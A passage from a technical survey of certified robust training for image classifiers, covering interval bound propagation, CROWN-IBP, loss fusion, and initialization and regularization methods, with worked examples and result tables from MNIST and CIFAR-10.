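These figures may understate the problem in plain IBP, because the network without batch normalization seems to have had Shi and colleagues' other remedies, including a regularizer meant to balance the neurons. In the same comparison, the network with full batch normalization has the same errors as their complete method. The network without it has a verified error of 69.91%, which differs from the 69.43% they report elsewhere for plain IBP without normalization.

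In a separate comparison of two warmup lengths, plain IBP left more neurons inactive after the shorter warmup, possibly because a faster ramp produces wide intervals before the network has learned other ways to narrow them. The number of active neurons also depends on the type of bound. CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds that are tight for both active and inactive neurons, and it left about 19% of neurons active without any balancing regularizer. This supports the idea that IBP's relaxation error causes the imbalance.

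### Tightness at initialization

An interval is loose if it is wider than the true range of outputs, which can itself be wide. Morawiecki and colleagues illustrate this by repeatedly rotating a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight rotations, the true square is back where it started, but IBP has put a new box around the rotated previous box each time, so the last box is 16 times too wide.

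Mao and colleagues calculated how tight the bounds are in a random network, where tightness is the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius. Take two layers without activation functions, with k hidden units between them and independent Gaussian weights of standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Each input is connected to each output by k paths, one through each hidden unit. IBP adds up the absolute values of the k products of weights, and each has an average of (2/π)σ₁σ₂. The true radius depends on the absolute value of their sum, in which terms of opposite sign cancel, so its average is only about √(2k/π) · σ₁σ₂. The ratio of the two expected radii is therefore

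tightness ≈ √(π/(2k)).

With 500 hidden units, this is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide.

In a linear network with L layers and at least k units in each hidden layer, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For six layers and k = 500, this limit is 0.056³, or less than 0.0002.

Smaller initial weights can prevent the widths from exploding, but they don't change the tightness, because the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ cancel out of the ratio.

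Mao and colleagues also proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network is √2 times as tight as the linear one, because ReLU switches off about half of the hidden units. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. For deeper ReLU networks, the evidence is experimental. In untrained variants of CNN-7, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the linear theory predicts.

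### How training changes tightness

The proof that IBP training raises tightness relies on the strong assumption that the weights affect the IBP radius much more, in relative terms, than they affect the true radius. Let M be the largest factor by which the network truly widens a box. It is enough if the relative gradient of the true radius is at most 1/(1 + 4M) times that of the IBP radius, which is one fifth when M = 1. The theorem also assumes a linear network with the same tightness for every input-output pair. Under these assumptions, a small gradient step on the part of the loss due to ε does not lower the tightness. Mao and colleagues have formalized all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but the theorem doesn't show that real training runs meet its conditions.

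IBP training raises tightness in ReLU networks, as the measurements at 2/255 and 8/255 showed. When Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, tightness increased with the radius, reaching 0.98. They approximated tightness by its value for very small boxes, in which no ReLU changes state. On a similar MNIST network, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% off at 0.1.

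Depth makes the adaptation harder. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose up to seven layers and then fell, while tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. They conclude that tightening the bounds of the deepest networks takes away too much of their flexibility. Making a CNN-7 up to 16 times wider kept increasing the share of certified training images, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This fits the theory, since extra width loosens the initial bounds much less than extra depth.

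### When IBP training provably converges

Tighter bounds do not guarantee that training succeeds. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved the first convergence result for IBP training in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Their result applies to a two-class network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units. The hidden weights start as independent standard normal values. Each output weight is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and the output is the weighted sum divided by √k. Each of the N training images has d values between ε and 1, and no two images may become multiples of each other under the permitted perturbations. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

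For any chosen failure probability q, training then reaches zero IBP error on the training set with probability at least 1 − q, provided that the radius is small enough and the network wide enough. Leaving out constant factors, the conditions are

ε < q²λ² / (d^2.5 · N⁴)

and

k ≥ ( d^1.5 · N⁴ / (q²λ² − ε · d^2.5 · N⁴) )².

A second limit on ε, roughly qλ/(dN²), is usually weaker. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of an N × N matrix that describes how, at initialization, an update on one image changes the bounds for the others. Wang and colleagues prove that λ is positive, so training can improve the bounds for all the images together. The formulas above follow the proof because the printed theorem contains errors, including N³ instead of N⁴ in the first limit on ε and a plus sign in the width condition, which Wang (2022) corrects to a minus in *Towards Theoretical Analysis and Empirical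 Improvement of Certified Robust Training*.

The condition on ε comes from the initial loss. The proof works only while the hidden weights stay close to their initial values, which they do for a time that grows with √k. In ordinary training, the initial loss has an upper bound that doesn't depend on k, so a wide enough network always has time to converge. With IBP, this bound includes a term proportional to √k · dε, because the interval widths of all k hidden units add up. A wider network then has more time to converge but may also need more, so widening it helps only if ε is small enough. For larger ε, the theorem offers no guarantee at any width. Training may still converge in that case, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

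They are also far from practical values. MNIST has about 11,000 training images of the digits 2 and 5, with 784 pixels each. If we take q = 0.1 and λ = 1 for illustration and ignore the constants, ε would have to be below about 10⁻²⁵.

Training can fail even in a shallow network. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on these two digits for 70 epochs, with ε fixed from the start. At ε = 0.04, the training error remained at a few per cent even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger radii, up to 0.2, it came close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

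A calculation for the network in the theorem suggests why. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.2, the interval at a hidden unit has an average radius of about 125 at initialization, while the value at its centre has a standard deviation of at most 28 across random weights. Nearly all the units are therefore unstable, and the radii dominate the bounds from the first layer on. Wang and colleagues conjecture a different partial explanation, that λ becomes very small when the perturbation is large.

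The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks. It also applies only to a fixed radius ε, so it doesn't establish how long a schedule that raises ε needs to be.

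## Using tighter bounds while the radius grows

IBP's bounds are loosest at the start of the ramp, before the weights have adapted to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train with a tighter bound at first and gradually replace it with the IBP bound as ε grows. Their method, CROWN-IBP, takes the tighter bound from CROWN, an earlier verification method that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its input.

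### How CROWN-IBP bounds the margins

CROWN-IBP first runs IBP through the whole network, which gives every ReLU an input interval from l to u. It then replaces each ReLU by straight lines. An active ReLU is already the line z, and an inactive one is the line 0. An unstable ReLU lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and CROWN sets its slope α to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines.

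A backward pass then starts from the output. The margin between the true class and another class is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound on the margin, the pass replaces each output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the pass can repeat the step until it reaches the image. The result is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin in the box. Its minimum is easy to find, since each pixel takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest value if negative.

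The small network from the worked example shows the gain from tighter bounds. It has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. At the input (1.2, 1) with ε = 0.5, the inputs to the two ReLUs lie in [1.2, 3.2] and [−0.8, 1.2], so the first unit is active and the second is unstable. IBP combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives m ≥ 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.5.

In the backward pass, h₁ becomes x₁ + x₂. Because h₂ has a negative weight, the pass uses its upper line, 0.6(x₁ − x₂) + 0.48. Therefore

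m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.6(x₁ − x₂) − 0.48 − 0.5 = 0.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 0.98.

CROWN-IBP's linear lower bound has a minimum of 0.1, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, so CROWN-IBP, unlike IBP, certifies the input. The true minimum is 0.5. The backward pass gives a tighter bound than IBP because it adds up the coefficients of x₁, which partly cancel, before computing the worst case.

During training, CROWN-IBP mixes the two lower bounds on each margin:

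bound = β · (linear bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound).

Both are valid lower bounds, so their mixture is too. With β = 1/2, the mixed bound in the example is −0.2. The certified loss is the cross-entropy on these mixed bounds, and κ sets its weight relative to the ordinary loss, as before. β usually falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the ramp, so the full-radius phase is plain IBP. The clean phase needs no bounds.

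### What the backward pass costs

In a network with L layers of n neurons each and K classes, where K is much smaller than n, an ordinary pass takes about Ln² operations per image.

| Method | Order of operations per image | Cost relative to an ordinary pass |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Ln² | about 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | K · Ln² | grows with K |
| Full CROWN | L²n³ | grows with L · n |

The factor K appears because the backward pass carries one row of coefficients for every margin, and each row costs about as much as an ordinary pass. (The true class needs no row, so there are really K − 1.)

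Full CROWN also uses backward passes to compute the input intervals of the inner ReLUs. It treats every inner neuron as an output, which takes one row per neuron. For a CIFAR-10 image, the first layer of CNN-7 alone has 65,536 neurons, while the network has ten outputs. CROWN-IBP avoids this by taking the inner intervals from IBP. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its total training time was 1.5 to 3.5 times that of IBP. This is less than the factor K suggests, partly because CROWN-IBP computes the linear bound only during the ramp.

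### Results on long schedules

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the original paper's largest network. The table gives each method's lowest verified error across three κ schedules, with the same network's standard error in brackets.

| Dataset | Test radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.47% (2.12%) | 7.02% (1.82%) |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 14.80% (2.74%) | 12.06% (2.17%) |
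| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.19% (39.22%) | 46.03% (28.48%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.81% (58.43%) | 66.94% (54.02%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 78.12% (68.97%) | 76.80% (66.06%) |

CROWN-IBP has lower verified and standard errors in every row. At 8/255, its verified error is 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points lower when both methods use the same κ schedule.

IBP and CROWN-IBP both trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, CROWN-IBP trained for twice as many epochs as IBP, but most of its advantage at a radius of 0.4 remains when both train for 100 epochs.

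Training also failed less often with CROWN-IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 for 200 epochs, with κ falling to 1/2. The median verified errors were close, at 75.59% for IBP and 74.69% for CROWN-IBP, but the worst IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%, against 76.66% for the worst CROWN-IBP network. On ten small MNIST networks at 0.4, trained with no ordinary loss, the worst verified error was 37.42% for IBP and 24.56% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP also had lower verified errors when they varied the ramp length.

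These results fit the idea that loose bounds cause the early trouble. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the linear and IBP bounds on the training images. The linear bound was much tighter when the ramp began, and the difference shrank almost to zero as the network adapted to IBP. They argue that the tighter bound keeps the certified loss in a reasonable range during this adaptation.

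### Removing the factor for the number of classes

The factor K is tolerable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 200 of TinyImageNet or the 1,000 of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues removed it with a technique they call loss fusion. Let vᵢ be the score of class i minus the score of the true class. The cross-entropy loss is then ln S, where

S = Σ exp(vᵢ), with the sum over all classes.

CROWN-IBP bounds every vᵢ separately and then computes the loss. Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output and bounds it directly, so the backward pass carries a single row of coefficients regardless of the number of classes. To bound S, it replaces each exponential with the line joining the endpoints of its graph over the interval of vᵢ.

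The resulting bound can also be tighter, because the same worst-case image must apply to all the classes. Suppose there are two wrong classes with v₁ = x and v₂ = −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Bounding them separately allows both to equal 1, so S is at most 1 + 2e, or 6.44, and the loss is at most 1.86. With loss fusion, the terms in x cancel and S is at most 4.09, so the loss is at most 1.41, which is its true maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that loss fusion is never looser than the separate bounds if both use the same intervals for the vᵢ.

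On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a CNN-7 with batch normalization reached a verified error of 66.62% with loss fusion, compared with 69.56% for plain IBP. The three larger architectures tested also improved on IBP, but none beat CNN-7. Loss fusion halved CNN-7's memory use, from 20.5 to 10.3 gigabytes. On TinyImageNet, every network ran out of memory without loss fusion, and the best verified error with it was 84.14%, one point lower than IBP's. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, the best verified error was 91.27%, compared with the 93.87% Gowal and colleagues reported for IBP.

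When Shi and colleagues shortened the warmup, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse than plain IBP. A possible reason is that the intervals for the vᵢ come from IBP, so the condition in the proof fails just when IBP is loose. A fast ramp leaves the network less time to tighten those intervals. Suppose IBP puts v for a single wrong class between −20 and 20, while a backward pass could show that v is at most 2. The ordinary CROWN-IBP loss is then at most ln(1 + e²), or 2.1. The straight line over the IBP interval reaches 0.55e²⁰ at v = 2, so the fused loss is 19.4, close to the IBP loss of 20.

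### Why training returns to interval bounds

Even if a tighter bound helps at the start of training, it usually hurts at large radii. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five different relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The table gives their results, converted to verified errors, for a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST at 0.3 and a four-layer one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

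| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 13.2% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 16.3% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | 24.6% | 75.7% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 29.8% | out of memory |

HBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear expressions for everything else. DeepZ uses two parallel lines for each unstable ReLU. IBP is the loosest of the five relaxations, but it gave the best network in both columns. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the only tighter relaxation to beat it was CROWN-IBP, by 0.7 points, on a fully connected network for images of clothing.

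HBox is the clearest case, because it provably certifies every input that IBP certifies. The best hBox network must therefore be at least as good as the best IBP network. Training with hBox still produced a worse network, so the difficulty must lie in the optimization.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network with an older linear relaxation while ε rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The second layer's weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. They also point out that the IBP computation is an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, which takes the two ends of the input box and returns the margin bounds. Training with IBP is therefore much like training any other classifier, whereas the computation for a linear relaxation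 is more complicated.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties besides tightness that affect training. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. CROWN lacks it because the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1.

The neuron y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, shows this. At w = −0.1, the ReLU's input interval is [−1.1, 0.9], so CROWN uses slope 0 and gives a lower bound of 1 on y. At w = 0.1, the interval is [−0.9, 1.1], so CROWN uses slope 1 and gives a lower bound of only 0.1. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, and IBP gives exactly that. When training to raise the CROWN bound from w = 0.1, the gradient points towards larger w, and w has to reach 1 before the bound returns to 1.

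The example also shows how a relaxation that is usually tighter than IBP can give looser bounds on a particular network, as happened when Zhang and colleagues checked IBP-trained networks with CROWN. The choice of line causes the looseness here, since a slope of 0 would have given the exact bound. Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN with suitable lines is always tighter than IBP.

The other property is sensitivity, or how strongly the bounds bend as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient, write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ, and define sensitivity as the highest degree that can occur. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds consist of straight pieces. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the formulas give up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and up to 60,000 for CROWN and DeepZ.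 These are worst-case limits, and real bounds may bend much less, but such complicated functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Every relaxation that did worse than IBP is discontinuous, sensitive or both. HBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP are both. This is only a correlation across five methods, so Jovanović and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they made IBP worse on purpose. They widened each interval before the ReLU by a fixed amount of 1 on both sides, and the verified error on MNIST rose to 20.0%. They then let the widening vary between 0 and 1 with sudden jumps, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With few jumps, the verified error was 18.2%, slightly better than with the fixed widening. With a thousand times as many, it averaged 43.0%, although the bounds were still tighter than the fixed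 ones. Jumps alone can therefore harm training, but a few may be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations by changing their lines, but removing one defect often introduced another or loosened the bound, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

Lee, Lee and colleagues give a second account in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. They tracked the loss during training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 10 clean epochs and a 120-epoch ramp. The loss started at 1.64 for IBP and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1. By the end, IBP had the lower loss, and its best verified error was 73.19%, compared with 75.82% for CROWN-IBP. Throughout training, the IBP loss varied little along the direction of each update. The CROWN-IBP loss varied much more, and its gradient changed sharply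 from one step to the next in the middle of the ramp.

Lee and colleagues base their explanation on the linear function of the input that each relaxation produces. They prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one update, and two of the limit's three terms depend on this function's coefficients. In IBP the bounding lines are flat, so the coefficients are zero and both terms vanish. Jovanović and colleagues object that the proof assumes a kind of smoothness that CROWN-IBP and other discontinuous relaxations don't have. The measurements don't depend on the proof, however, and Lee and colleagues also tested the idea with a variant of CROWN-IBP in which more of the lower lines are flat. Its bounds were about as tight as CROWN-IBP's at the start, its loss was about as smooth as IBP's, and its verified error was 70.92%.

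### The exception at small radii

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 to the end and certified the network with the linear bound, because an earlier method based on linear relaxations had already beaten IBP at that radius. This gave the largest improvement in their comparison, from 55.19% to 46.03%. Lee and colleagues also note that linear relaxations tend to perform better at small radii.

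A likely reason is that IBP's restrictions on the weights reduce accuracy more than a small radius requires. At 2/255 the IBP network misclassified 39.22% of unperturbed images and the CROWN-IBP network 28.48%. At 8/255 any certifiable network must lose much of its accuracy anyway, so a tighter bound improves accuracy less, and its harder optimization matters more.

Later work supports the view that optimization difficulties limit training with tighter bounds. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They prove that this average has no jumps, even if the original loss does, and that local minima become shallower. On one small network, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the CROWN loss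 rough, 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

The first method estimates the gradient of the average by comparing loss values at 256 randomly changed copies of the weights. The next table gives verified errors, checked with a complete verifier, for a small convolutional network.

| Dataset | Radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
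|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 8.77% | 9.96% | 12.98% | 8.47% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 22.77% | 33.31% | 26.00% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.31% | 63.28% | 65.91% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.28% | 77.03% | 78.25% | 77.81% |

In every row, smoothing makes IBP worse, and CROWN with smoothing beats IBP with smoothing. But ordinary IBP training still gives the best result at the two larger radii. The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because 256 copies give only a rough estimate of the gradient and the method took too much compute for long training or careful tuning.

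Their faster method averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the network, so each training step takes only twice as much computation. Averaging gradients cannot fully account for jumps, because the gradients on either side of a jump do not reflect it, but the method works well at small radii. A five-layer network with 1.25 million weights, trained this way with CROWN bounds, reached a verified error of 40.66% at 2/255. A CNN-7 trained with plain IBP had 44.01%, although it has about 14 times as many weights. The best CNN-7, trained with a method that combines IBP bounds with adversarial attacks, reached 36.76%. Balauca and colleagues could not train a CNN-7 with CROWN bounds because computing them takes too long.

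### Changing the neurons instead of the bounds

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a parameterized ramp, ParamRamp, to stop neurons from dying during IBP training. It rises like ReLU and then bends again at a point that training adjusts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ParamRamp lowered the verified error to 65.08% with a 3,200-epoch schedule.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance. The neuron outputs the largest difference between any input and its corresponding weight, plus a bias. If no input changes by more than ε, the neuron's output can't either. This holds at every layer, so the bounds don't widen with depth. An image is certified if the correct class's score leads every other by more than 2ε. These networks reached a verified error of 64.90% at 8/255 after 800 epochs.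 They avoid the explosion of interval bounds, but Jovanović and colleagues note that they have their own optimization difficulties.

Tighter bounds and new neurons lowered IBP's verified error of 70.81% by up to six points, but the published schedules that achieved this ran for 800 to 3,200 epochs. CROWN-IBP may not need that many, since Zhang and colleagues' best 200-epoch run at 8/255, on a smaller network, had a verified error of 70.51%.

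## Initialization, batch normalization and regularizers that shorten the warmup

During a long ramp, training can narrow the bounds while the perturbation radius is still small. Shi and colleagues tried to shorten the ramp by starting with narrow bounds and keeping more neurons active. They still trained with plain interval bounds, but they changed the size of the initial weights and the placement of batch normalization, and added two penalties to the loss during the warmup. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an 80-epoch ramp and 160 epochs in total, these changes lowered CNN-7's verified error from 69.43% to 65.58%.

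They also dropped the gradual transition from the ordinary loss to the certified loss by setting κ to 0 from the start. The loss during the ramp is therefore the certified loss plus the two penalties.

### Weights with a difference gain of 1

In a layer whose neurons have n inputs each, the expected interval width grows by the difference gain, (n/2) · E|W|. Shi and colleagues draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and choose its standard deviation σ so that the gain is exactly 1. The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), so the condition is

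(n/2) · σ · √(2/π) = 1, which gives σ = √(2π)/n.

They call this IBP initialization. In 100 random trials with the layer sizes of CNN-7, the measured gain was between 1.00 and 1.01.

Standard initializations make the standard deviation of a layer's weights proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. IBP initialization makes it proportional to 1/n, so the ratio between the two is largest in layers with many inputs. The table gives the standard deviation of the weights in each layer of CNN-7.

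| Layer | Inputs per neuron | IBP initialization | Xavier, uniform | Xavier, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 0.093 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Convolutions 2 and 3 | 576 | 0.0044 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Convolutions 4 and 5 | 1,152 | 0.0022 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 0.000076 | 0.0032 | 0.0055 |

With 1,152 inputs, σ is about 0.0022, compared with 0.029 for Gaussian Xavier weights. The ratio, 13.5, is the difference gain of the Gaussian Xavier weights. The fairer comparison is with 0.017, the value for uniform Xavier weights, because the earlier IBP recipes that used Xavier initialization used the uniform version.

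Such small weights have a side effect on the ordinary signal, meaning the values that the neurons take on an unperturbed image. Weights that keep the interval widths steady are too small to keep these values steady. For a ReLU network, the variance of the values changes from layer to layer by

Var(hᵢ) = (n/2) · Var(W) · Var(hᵢ₋₁) = (π/n) · Var(hᵢ₋₁).

With 1,152 inputs, the variance falls to 0.27% of its previous value, so the signal's typical size falls to about 5%. Over the six hidden layers of CNN-7, the formula implies that the signal shrinks by a factor of about 20 million. Shi and colleagues show that the lower and upper bounds keep a stable variance, but acknowledge that the ordinary values don't. They suspect this harms the early ramp, when ε is small and certified training is close to ordinary training.

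The initialization makes the intervals narrower in absolute terms but hardly any narrower relative to the signal. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales the interval widths and the signal by the same factor and leaves the tightness of the bounds unchanged. The initialization does reduce the very large certified loss that wide output intervals cause at the start of training.

Residual networks need a correction because some of their connections skip a layer and add its input to its output, so the next layer receives hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁. IBP also adds the two widths. If the layer has a gain of 1, the sum is twice as wide as the layer's input, and ten such connections would widen the intervals 1,024-fold. Shi and colleagues propose halving the weights that follow each residual connection, which has the same effect as halving the sum before later layers use it. The factor is 2 regardless of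 the number of inputs, so the same correction works for every layer size.

### Batch normalization after every hidden layer

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values using their mean μ and standard deviation s over the current batch. In a convolutional layer, all positions of a filter share the same μ and s. The result is

h′ = a · (h − μ)/s + b,

where training learns the scale a and the shift b. Shi and colleagues compute μ and s from the unperturbed images and use the same two numbers for the lower and upper bounds. For fixed μ and s, the normalization is an affine function of a single neuron, so the interval rule handles it without any loss of tightness. It multiplies the width by |a|/s.

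Earlier networks for certified training used batch normalization in only some layers or not at all. Xu and colleagues' CNN-7, for example, had it after the convolutions but not after the hidden fully connected layer. Shi and colleagues added batch normalization to every hidden layer.

Subtracting the mean makes a neuron less likely to die. Suppose a neuron takes the values −5, −4, −3 and −2 on four images, and its interval extends 0.4 to either side. It is inactive on all four, so its incoming weights receive no gradient from them. The mean is −3.5, and subtracting it gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The neuron is now active on the last two images, so its weights can receive gradients from them. The learned shift b can undo this, but only if training moves the neuron away from its balanced starting point.

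Dividing by the standard deviation can't change a neuron's state directly, because it leaves the signs of both bounds unchanged. Yet it helped at least as much as subtracting the mean when Shi and colleagues tested the two operations separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the 160-epoch schedule:

| Operations used | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
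| Neither | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Scaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

They conjecture that scaling makes the network easier to optimize, as it does in ordinary training, so training relies less on switching neurons off to reduce the loss. The errors fall as the share of active neurons rises, but the extra active neurons may not be the cause, since normalization also helps networks trained without any bounds. Even with both operations, three quarters of the neurons end up inactive.

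Batch normalization also interferes with the new initialization. Making a layer's weights ten times smaller shrinks both the spread of its values and the width of its intervals by the same factor, so dividing by s cancels the change. With Gaussian weights, the normalized widths at initialization should therefore grow by about √(n/π) per layer for any σ. Across CNN-7, this compounds to a factor of about 20 million, roughly in line with the factor of 12 million that Shi and colleagues measured in the first epoch with normalization and standard weights.

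But with IBP initialization, they measured much less growth. They report the logarithm of the ratio between the widths in the last layer and at the input:

| Initialization | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.29 | 13.08 | 11.90 |
| IBP | 11.56 | 11.97 | 11.24 |

If these are natural logarithms, the bounds were about 110 times narrower in the first epoch and about twice as narrow in the fourth. The size of the updates may explain the early difference. Adam typically changes a weight by up to about the learning rate, here 0.0005, in each step. This is almost a quarter of a typical weight of 0.0022 but only 3% of a typical weight of 0.017, so the network with smaller weights can move away from its loose random starting point much faster. Shi and colleagues don't test this explanation. They leave an initialization that takes normalization into account to future work.

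### A penalty on wide intervals

The initialization affects only the start of training, so Shi and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the intervals narrow throughout the warmup. Morawiecki and colleagues had already penalized the widths of hidden intervals in 2019, but the newer penalty compares these widths with the width of the input interval.

Let wᵢ be the average interval width before the ReLU in hidden layer i, taken over the current batch, and let w₀ be the average width at the input. With m hidden layers, the tightness penalty is

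L_tight = (1/(τm)) · Σ ReLU(τ − w₀/wᵢ), summed over the hidden layers.

The tolerance τ is 0.5 in all their experiments. A layer adds nothing to the penalty as long as its intervals are on average at most twice (1/τ) as wide as those at the input. A layer with intervals four times as wide as the input's adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the sum, and no layer can add more than 0.5. A smaller τ would allow wider intervals.

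Because the penalty levels off, it has little effect on extremely wide intervals. If a layer's intervals are four times as wide as the input's, narrowing them by 1% lowers its term by about 0.0025. If they are 4,000 times as wide, the reduction is only 0.0000025. The penalty has the most effect on layers whose intervals are slightly too wide, which at first are likely to be the early layers. This may be why it works better with the new initialization. In the training curves, the penalty fell faster when training minimized it, and in the early epochs it fell fastest when the network also used the new initialization.

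### A penalty on unbalanced neurons

The other penalty counteracts the tendency of IBP training to switch neurons off. Shi and colleagues compare how much the active and inactive neurons contribute to the mean and the variance of the layer, rather than counting the neurons in each group, because the counts change in jumps and provide no gradient.

Let c be the centre of a neuron's interval before the ReLU, and let c̄ be the average of c over the layer. For each layer, they compute two ratios:

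α = (sum of c over the active neurons) / (−sum of c over the inactive neurons)

β = (sum of (c − c̄)² over the active neurons) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over the inactive neurons).

Both ratios are positive, and a value of 1 means that the two groups contribute equally. The penalty is

L_relu = (1/(τm)) · Σ [ReLU(τ − min(α, 1/α)) + ReLU(τ − min(β, 1/β))],

again summed over the hidden layers. With τ = 0.5, it is zero when both ratios lie between 1/2 and 2 in every layer. Almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training, so Shi and colleagues apply the penalty only once there is at least one active and one inactive neuron.

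In a layer of five neurons, with one active at centre 1 and four inactive at centre −2, α is 1/8, which is 0.375 below the tolerance. Training could bring α to 1 by raising the active neuron's centre to 8, without activating any other neuron. But c̄ would then be 0 and β would be 64/16 = 4, so 1/β = 0.25 would still be 0.25 below the tolerance. If a second neuron becomes active instead, with both active centres at 3, then α = 6/6 = 1 and β = 18/12 = 1.5, and the penalty disappears. In this example, the β term penalizes a layer that relies on a single very large activation.

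The complete loss during the warmup is

L = certified loss + λ · (L_tight + L_relu), with λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/target radius).

The weight λ starts at λ₀, falls to λ₀/2 when ε is halfway to its target, and reaches zero at the end of the ramp. The full-radius phase then minimizes only the certified loss, so the penalties aid training during the warmup without changing the final objective. Because ε grows slowly during the first quarter of the ramp, λ stays close to λ₀ while the bounds are loosest.

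For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.5. L_tight is at most 1 and L_relu at most 2, so together they add at most 1.5 to the loss. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the penalties can affect early training but can't dominate a certified loss of normal size.

### What each change contributed

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different combinations of the changes, five times each. The shorter schedule in the table has one clean epoch, 20 epochs in which the radius increases and 49 at full radius. The longer schedule has one clean epoch, 80 with an increasing radius and 79 at full radius.

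| Batch normalization | IBP initialization | Penalties | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Standard error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | none | 70.18% | 69.43% | 57.08% |
| Convolutions only | no | none | 71.12% | 69.21% | 57.21% |
| Every hidden layer | no | none | 69.88% | 67.01% | 53.80% |
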